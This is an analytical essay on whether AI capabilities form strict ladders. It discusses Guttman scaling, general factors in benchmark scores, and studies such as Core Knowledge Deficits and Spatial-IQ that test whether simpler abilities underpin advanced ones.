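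Moravec's observation that machines find perception harder than reasoning has held up fairly well. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-5 did much better at mathematics than at visual processing. Brooks's suggestion to build the abilities to move around and survive first has held up less well, since language models learned to write and plan without them.

A defender of Brooks could reply that the models can do without bodies only because the people who wrote their training text had them. That is probably true, but it doesn't mean that each new system needs a body.

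The stronger view is that software without a body can never match human intelligence. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a publisher's announcement of Peter Denning's book *Turing's Mistake*, Denning rejects the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body and could therefore emerge in software. Language models show that a good deal of what people once counted as human intelligence can exist in a system with no body of its own, but they don't refute the stronger view, because they still lack some human abilities.

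### Replies in defence of ladders

One way to keep an order is to rank fewer pairs of the seven recurring rungs. Learning and memory can both sit below planning, with neither ranked above the other, and models of oneself and models of others can both sit above it in the same way. This partial order permits ten profiles, compared with eight for the strict ladder, so it rules out almost as much without depending on whether Hintze or ConsScale is right about the self.

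Another reply is to rank only one kind of system. The driving levels cover only cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* covers only AI agents, and defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. ConsScale covers both robots and software agents, which is why it is hard to apply to an agent that has no body to sense. A narrower ladder can't compare a chatbot with a dog, but few practical decisions require that comparison.

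Ladders are also easy to remember. A driver who knows her car is at level 2 knows she has to watch the road, and she couldn't learn that as quickly from a radar chart with nine spokes. Even Birch and colleagues, who want profiles, say researchers have to be pragmatic about how many dimensions to use, because no number would capture every interesting difference.

A short list of stages helps communication only if readers understand what makes one stage higher than another. OpenAI presented its five stages as a way to track progress in AI. Communications of the ACM calls the same list an "adoption hierarchy" and puts it under a heading about what the machines are "in charge of". Denning and Lewis say that OpenAI's list was inspired by a pyramid by S. M. Sohn, which goes from AI assistants in business to AI in charge of government. Some readers will therefore see the list as a forecast of better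 software, while others will see it as a plan for handing control to AI.

### Building a ladder that could be wrong

A ladder is more useful if its author states in advance what would refute it. Doing so takes five steps, shown here for a ladder that rises from memory to planning to self-modelling.

1. **Fix the kind of system.** This ladder covers any system built around a language model. Whatever the developer supplies with the model, such as a notes file, counts as part of the system.
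2. **Name the relation.** The claim is enabling dependence: no system of this kind can plan without memory or model itself without planning. Inclusion would be the wrong choice. Birch and colleagues suggest that connecting experience over time may help animals evolve a richer sense of self, but they think that either is conceivable without the other.
3. **Define a separate test for each rung.** No test should require the capability on another rung.
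4. **List the forbidden profiles.** Three capabilities allow eight profiles, and a strict ladder forbids four of them.
5. **Look for systems that have those profiles.** Testing ordinary systems that probably have all three capabilities would take longer and reveal less.

The tests can be based on animal research. Psychologists test an animal's memory by checking whether it remembers what happened, where and when. A tester could check an agent's memory in the same way, by telling it that 40 chairs arrived at the town hall on Tuesday, then asking about them in a new conversation.

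Researchers test for planning by checking whether an animal prepares for a future event in a way that past rewards can't explain. A tester could give an AI agent an unfamiliar delivery route on which it must first go the wrong way to collect a key. The prompt should contain all the facts, and the task should fit in one conversation. If the task took a week, a system with no lasting memory would fail, and its failure would seem to support the ladder only because the task required lasting memory.

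For self-modelling, the agent could predict which of 200 new questions it will get wrong. It passes if it predicts these better than another model that has the same records of the agent's past answers. Having the agent pick out notes it wrote last month would be a poor test, because that requires memory by definition.

The strict ladder permits a system with none of the three capabilities, with memory alone, with memory and planning, or with all three. These are the profiles it forbids:

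| Memory | Planning | Self-modelling | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | A language model without a notes file |
| No | No | Yes | A small model trained mainly to estimate its own confidence |
| Yes | No | Yes | The same small model with a notes file |
| No | Yes | Yes | A strong reasoning model without a notes file |

A language model without a notes file is a counterexample to the strict ladder, whether or not it can model itself, because it can plan without memory. It can solve the delivery problem, but in a new conversation it has no information about the chairs.

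The ladder's author might reply that the text of the current conversation counts as memory. That is a new definition of memory and needs a new test. It also makes the claim much less interesting, since every system needs access to the facts of a problem while working on it.

A better repair is to put memory and planning side by side, with self-modelling above both. This order rules out three of the eight possible profiles. The next system to test is the strong reasoning model without a notes file. If it predicts its own mistakes better than another model can, self-modelling doesn't need lasting memory, and the repaired order is also wrong.

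One exception isn't enough to refute a ladder, because tests can give wrong results. Suppose each test wrongly fails 5% of the systems that have the capability. Out of 100 systems with all three capabilities, nine or ten would then appear to have a forbidden profile. A tester who finds an exception should repeat the tests, especially the one the system failed, with new questions and several prompts.

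## Testing whether capabilities depend on one another

One well-tested exception can refute a strict ladder of capabilities, but it is harder to show that one capability depends on another. Researchers can compare which capabilities different systems have, measure whether scores rise and fall together, or check whether a system that solves a problem can also solve its parts. These methods all rely on observation, which Pearl calls "seeing". Enabling dependence is a claim about intervention, or "doing", because it concerns what would happen to the higher capability if someone removed the lower one. The most direct test is therefore to remove the lower capability, which is hard to do without damaging anything else.

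### Five systems on four rungs

In 1944 the social scientist Louis Guttman published a way to check whether test items form a hierarchy. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes all the easier ones, so we can work out which items someone passed from how many they passed. Arithmetic comes close, since a child who can do long division can nearly always add.

Suppose we test four robots and a language-model agent with a notes file. A 1 means that the system has the capability:

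| System | Recharges itself | Avoids obstacles | Remembers instructions | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language-model agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robots fit the ladder, but the agent has a forbidden profile. To judge how well the whole table fits, researchers calculate the coefficient of reproducibility:

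1 − (number of errors / number of entries)

The customary pass mark is 0.90, but whether this ladder reaches it depends on how researchers count errors. One method counts the fewest entries we must change to give every system a permitted profile. Changing the agent's 0011 to 1111 takes two changes out of 20 entries, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 and the ladder passes. Another method compares each profile with the ideal one for the same number of capabilities. The agent has two, so its ideal profile is 1100, which differs from 0011 in all four places. The coefficient is then 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 and the ladder fails.

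Even 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who always guessed the most common result for each capability would get 13 of the 20 entries right, or 0.65.

The coefficient also depends on which systems we include. If we add 15 more robots that fit the ladder, there are 80 entries, and the coefficient rises to 0.975 by one method and 0.95 by the other. The ladder now passes comfortably, even though its one exception, the agent that plans without avoiding obstacles, may be the system of most interest. The extra robots provide no evidence about whether the ladder applies to language models.

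Later methods, such as the one Rob Mokken proposed in 1971, use probabilities to allow for chance errors. That helps when tests are noisy, but an agent with no wheels or battery won't avoid obstacles or recharge itself however often we repeat the test.

Even a perfect scale wouldn't prove dependence, because the robots' manufacturers may all have added features in the same order.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

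Most published work uses AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, instead of passes and fails. Researchers then analyse the scores using factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities.

In 2023, before he became lead author of Google DeepMind's ten-faculty taxonomy, Ryan Burnell and his colleagues analysed the test scores of 29 language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance in the tests, at 33%. The factors correlated with one another, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

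Studies since then have mostly found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) estimated that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight sets of tasks in Danish. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, but two benchmarks that both require a lot of knowledge shared some variance that this factor did not explain.

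The studies from 2026 agree on a large general factor but not on its size:

- 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)
- almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which found up to three factors larger than random data would produce
- 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, all on mathematics, programming or academic knowledge

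A large general factor may partly reflect the choice of tests. If ten benchmarks all consist of difficult written questions, a model that is good at such questions will do well on all ten. The study of 156 models makes this point and recommends adding tests of more basic abilities.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model as one way to find out what each benchmark adds. The model splits each score into a general part, a part specific to the benchmark, and random error, and assumes that the general and specific parts are unrelated. The paper expresses doubt that abilities are really organised this way. Ilić and Gignac had already fitted a model of this type to AI scores and found a general factor and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

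### Why a correlation isn't a dependence

A general factor in models' test scores, as in people's, doesn't show that one ability depends on another. It may arise only because developers who spend more on a model improve most of its abilities at once. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

A real dependence, on the other hand, can produce a low correlation. Imagine testing 100 models on two pairs of skills:

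| | Addition and long division | French and German |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 10 | 45 |
| Only addition, or only French | 40 | 5 |
| Only long division, or only German | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 50 | 45 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.80 |

No model can do long division but not addition, so the results are consistent with long division depending completely on addition. The correlation between the two skills is only 0.33 because most models that can add haven't learned long division. French and German have a correlation of 0.80, presumably because developers who include one language in the training text usually include the other. But five models know German and not French, so German doesn't depend on French.

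Researchers testing for a dependence should therefore count the systems that have the higher skill but lack the lower one. A correlation can hide this number because it combines the count with those of systems that have both skills, only the lower one, or neither.

### Infant abilities in 230 models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether abilities that children develop early support more advanced ones in multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text. Their paper, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

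They chose 12 abilities and arranged them by the stages of childhood that the psychologist Jean Piaget described:

- **Infancy:** seeing where one object ends and another begins, knowing that objects stay in one piece and continue to exist when hidden, understanding space, and recognising that a thing can look different without changing
- **Middle childhood:** taking another person's viewpoint, predicting how objects will move, knowing that water poured into a taller glass is still the same amount, and understanding that dogs are a kind of animal
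- **Adolescence:** working out what others want, understanding mechanisms, and using tools

The team wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions. In one type, a video shows a ball going under one of several cups, someone moves the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. They tested 230 models with 11 prompts. They also asked each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a model couldn't do well just by preferring option A.

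Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, later gave the same questions to newer models. These are the percentages of right answers for five of the abilities:

| Ability | Guessing | People | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 40.0 | 88.1 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Taking another's viewpoint | 40.1 | 92.0 | 43.1 | 80.0 |
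| Predicting how objects move | 48.3 | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.8 |
| Working out what others want | 26.7 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Using tools | 22.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 99.6 |

(The people answered each question with the options in only one order, so the comparison with them is approximate.)

GPT-4o answered questions about tools better than people did, but it did little better than guessing on questions about what someone else can see. If AI capabilities depended on one another in the order children develop them, this combination shouldn't occur.

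Li and colleagues also calculated how strongly the scores for each pair of abilities correlated across models. Several advanced abilities correlated strongly with one another, some above 0.65. Three of the infant abilities, including knowing that hidden objects still exist, correlated only weakly with most of the later ones, with many correlations below 0.4. They concluded that simple abilities don't support advanced ones in these models the way they do in children.

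The conclusion may be right, but the weak correlations don't establish it. Addition and long division had a correlation of 0.33 in the example above, even though everyone who could do long division could also add. The better evidence is that individual models scored near the top on tools and near the bottom on viewpoints.

However, the study also found that performance on most of the 12 abilities, though not viewpoint-taking or predicting motion, predicted how well models scored on nearly all of 26 public benchmarks. Li and colleagues take this as support for the idea that advanced reasoning needs core knowledge. A general factor would explain the result just as well, since models that do better on one test usually do better on most others.

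They also found that as models got larger, they improved less on seven of the nine simpler abilities than on the advanced ones, and got worse at taking another's viewpoint. They inferred that increasing size wouldn't be enough to give models core knowledge. GPT-5 scores almost twice as high as GPT-4o on taking another's viewpoint, so the weakness wasn't permanent, but OpenAI changed much more than size between the two models.

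### The same gap in later tests

The gap between simple and advanced abilities has shrunk in some areas and persisted in others. When Cai and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to reason step by step and corrected the scores for guessing, it averaged 78.5 across the 12 abilities, almost the same as people's 79.1. But it scored only 37.5 on hidden objects, compared with 80.2 for people, a gap that the averages don't show.

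Other tests of viewpoint-taking gave similar results to the original study. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that models were good at working out intentions but bad at working out what others see. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation. A separate team, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024), tested 12 models in *Seeing Through Their Eyes* and found that skill at detecting objects correlated poorly with skill at taking another's viewpoint.

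*BabyVision* (2026) tested basic visual skills with 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a leading model in January 2026, did well on tests of expert knowledge but scored 49.7 on these questions, below the average six-year-old. Adults averaged 94.1.

All of these studies compare scores on different sets of questions, which leaves a gap in the evidence. A model that loses track of hidden balls may still do well on questions about tools because nothing in those questions is hidden. To close the gap, researchers need to test the higher and lower abilities in the same situation.

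### Counting boxes in a pile

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of stacked objects to test whether capabilities depend on one another. The main task, taken from a psychological test for children, is to count all the objects in a pile, including hidden ones that must be there because something is resting on them.

The researchers also asked nine simpler questions about the same picture, such as how many columns and layers the pile has and how many objects are visible. They asked each question separately, so a model couldn't use its earlier answers. They could then take the cases where a model got a harder question right and check how often it also got the simpler ones right:

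| | Right total | Columns and layers right, when the visible count was right | Columns and supports right, when the hidden-object answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 78.2% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 56.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 48.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 56.2% | 28.4% |

(Each percentage in the last two columns is an average over two simpler questions.)

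When Claude Opus 4.6 counted the visible objects correctly, it answered questions about the pile's columns and layers correctly only about half the time. Models with similar totals also seemed to reach them differently. When Qwen3.5-27B got both the visible and the hidden objects right, it also got the total right in 88.9% of cases, close to the 90.6% for people. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 48.0% of such cases.

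People don't always follow the expected steps either. When they miscounted the visible objects, they still gave the right total about 59% of the time. Some of these cases may be slips on one question that they didn't repeat on the next. But people can also find the total without counting the visible objects, by subtracting the empty spaces from a full block. For example, if a pile fills a 4 × 4 × 4 block except for three spaces, the total is 64 − 3 = 61. Both people and models did better on fuller piles, as we would expect if some of them used this method.

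Getting the simpler answers right was linked to getting the total right. Differences in how easy the pictures were and how good the models were could produce such a link on their own. After the researchers allowed for both, accuracy on the total was still about 20 percentage points higher when the visible count was right, and about 16 points higher when the answer about the hidden objects was right. Rim and colleagues say this shows only whether answers are consistent with the expected steps. It doesn't show that anyone needs those steps, or that a person or model who got every step right used them to reach the total.

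### Adding and removing skills

To find out whether a higher skill depends on a lower one, researchers have to experiment. They can teach the lower skill, supply its results (as in the bar-chart test described earlier), train a system without it, or disable it in a finished system.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) counts one skill as a prerequisite of another if learning the first reduces the training needed for the second. The paper reports sets of skills linked in this way in both artificial and real data. It also found that a model can learn a skill faster from a mixture of that skill and its prerequisites than from the skill alone.

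This definition is useful for designing a training course, but it describes a weak kind of prerequisite. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn to summarise Spanish news, but only 4,000 if it also learns to answer questions in Spanish. Answering questions then counts as a prerequisite, although the model can learn to summarise without it. Two skills can even be prerequisites of each other, as reading Spanish and reading Portuguese might be, in which case neither can be placed below the other in a hierarchy.

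These results favour training on a mixture of the lower and higher skills over a strict order in which the developer finishes training the lower skill before starting the higher one.

Rim and colleagues ran a newer experiment of this type with their piles of objects. They first trained a model on worked answers that went through the simpler questions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct total in the required format. The model did better on both the total and the simpler questions than one given ordinary training on the total alone. The simpler skills therefore seem to help, but the researchers explicitly don't claim to have proved them necessary.

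Removing a skill can provide stronger evidence, but what this shows depends on when the skill is removed. A driver who has always used a satnav may not find her way home without it, though drivers did so before satnavs existed. Similarly, disabling a skill in a finished model shows what that model uses. To learn whether other models of the same kind could do without the skill, researchers have to train one without it from the start.

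DeepMind did something similar with Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself, and it beat the earlier program 100 games to none. This shows that learning from human games wasn't necessary to play Go this well. It doesn't show that learning from them was harmful, because the engineers changed other things too.

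The opposite result, in which a model trained without a lower skill never learns the higher one, is harder to interpret. The higher skill may depend on the lower one, the model may have needed more training, or removing the lower skill may have damaged something else. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of unrelated material from a second model's training data. If only the model without the lower skill fails, even after much longer training, that would be good evidence of dependence in models of that design.

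For language models, the main difficulty is removing a basic skill. Counting, for example, appears in recipes, football reports and assembly instructions, so a developer could hardly remove it from the training data without damaging the rest. Clean experiments are easier with small models and artificial data, but their results may not apply to large models.

Even a clean experiment may not show whether one capability depends on another. For example, the introspection experiments gave strong evidence about which training lets a model detect injected thoughts, but they didn't identify any lower capability that detection requires.

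### Did the system really use the capability?

Someone defending a hierarchy can object that a system may pass the higher test without using the capability it is meant to measure. A model might answer questions about tools because it has read thousands of captions about hammers and nails, even if it can't work out how any tool functions. GPT-4o's results would then show only that the tool test was poor, not that the hierarchy was wrong.

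The objection is sometimes right, as Li and colleagues found when they looked for shortcuts. They made a second version of 45 of their questions, keeping the wording but changing the picture so that the right answer was reversed. For example, a straight bridge seems to narrow in the distance, although its width stays the same. A model that has learned to answer "the same width" for every picture of a bridge will get the original right and the altered version wrong.

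Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than guessing on the altered versions. Others did the reverse. Most did better than guessing on both, but unlike people, almost none did about equally well on the two. Models therefore probably use shortcuts to get many of their right answers on such tests, for simple abilities as well as advanced ones.

Poor tests can also make a system look less capable than it is. When the researchers included a short description of the ability in the prompt, average accuracy rose by more than 6%. At least some of the abilities that seemed missing were therefore latent, so a model that seems to lack a lower-level ability may still have it.

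A model that solves a task by an unusual method may still have the capability being tested. Someone who subtracts the empty spaces from the total number of spaces, for example, has counted the boxes. This method works for boxes of any colour, from any angle and in any room, as long as the person can tell which spaces are empty. A model that has only learned that piles in such pictures usually contain about a dozen boxes will fail on a bigger pile. A method should therefore be judged by whether it still works when conditions change, even if a child wouldn't use it.

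Li and colleagues consider whether AI could reach human-level intelligence without human-like core knowledge. They argue that other animals have some of the same core knowledge, so every intelligent agent may need it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but animals share ancestors with us and have to find food and avoid predators in the same physical world. Their similarity to us is therefore weak evidence about AI systems, which don't share that ancestry or face those pressures.

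Anyone defending a hierarchy of capabilities should say in advance which changes to a test would make a system without the lower capability fail. They can't save the hierarchy by accepting only counting by columns and layers as real counting, because that would make the dependence true by definition.

GPT-5 got almost every question about tools right but only 70% of those about hidden objects. A tester could show it a child who wants a ball that has rolled out of reach, and ask where the child should go. In half the scenes a rake is lying on the floor, and in the other half someone has just moved it from there to behind the sofa. Using an unfamiliar tool in some scenes would make any captions the model remembers less useful.

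If GPT-5 does well only when the tool is in view, then tool use requires knowing that hidden objects still exist only when the tool is hidden. The ladder would be right about that part of tool use but wrong about tool use in general. If GPT-5 does well in every scene, it can keep track of hidden objects, and the test with the cups failed to show this. If it fails with unfamiliar tools even when they are visible, the defender was right to suspect the original tool test.
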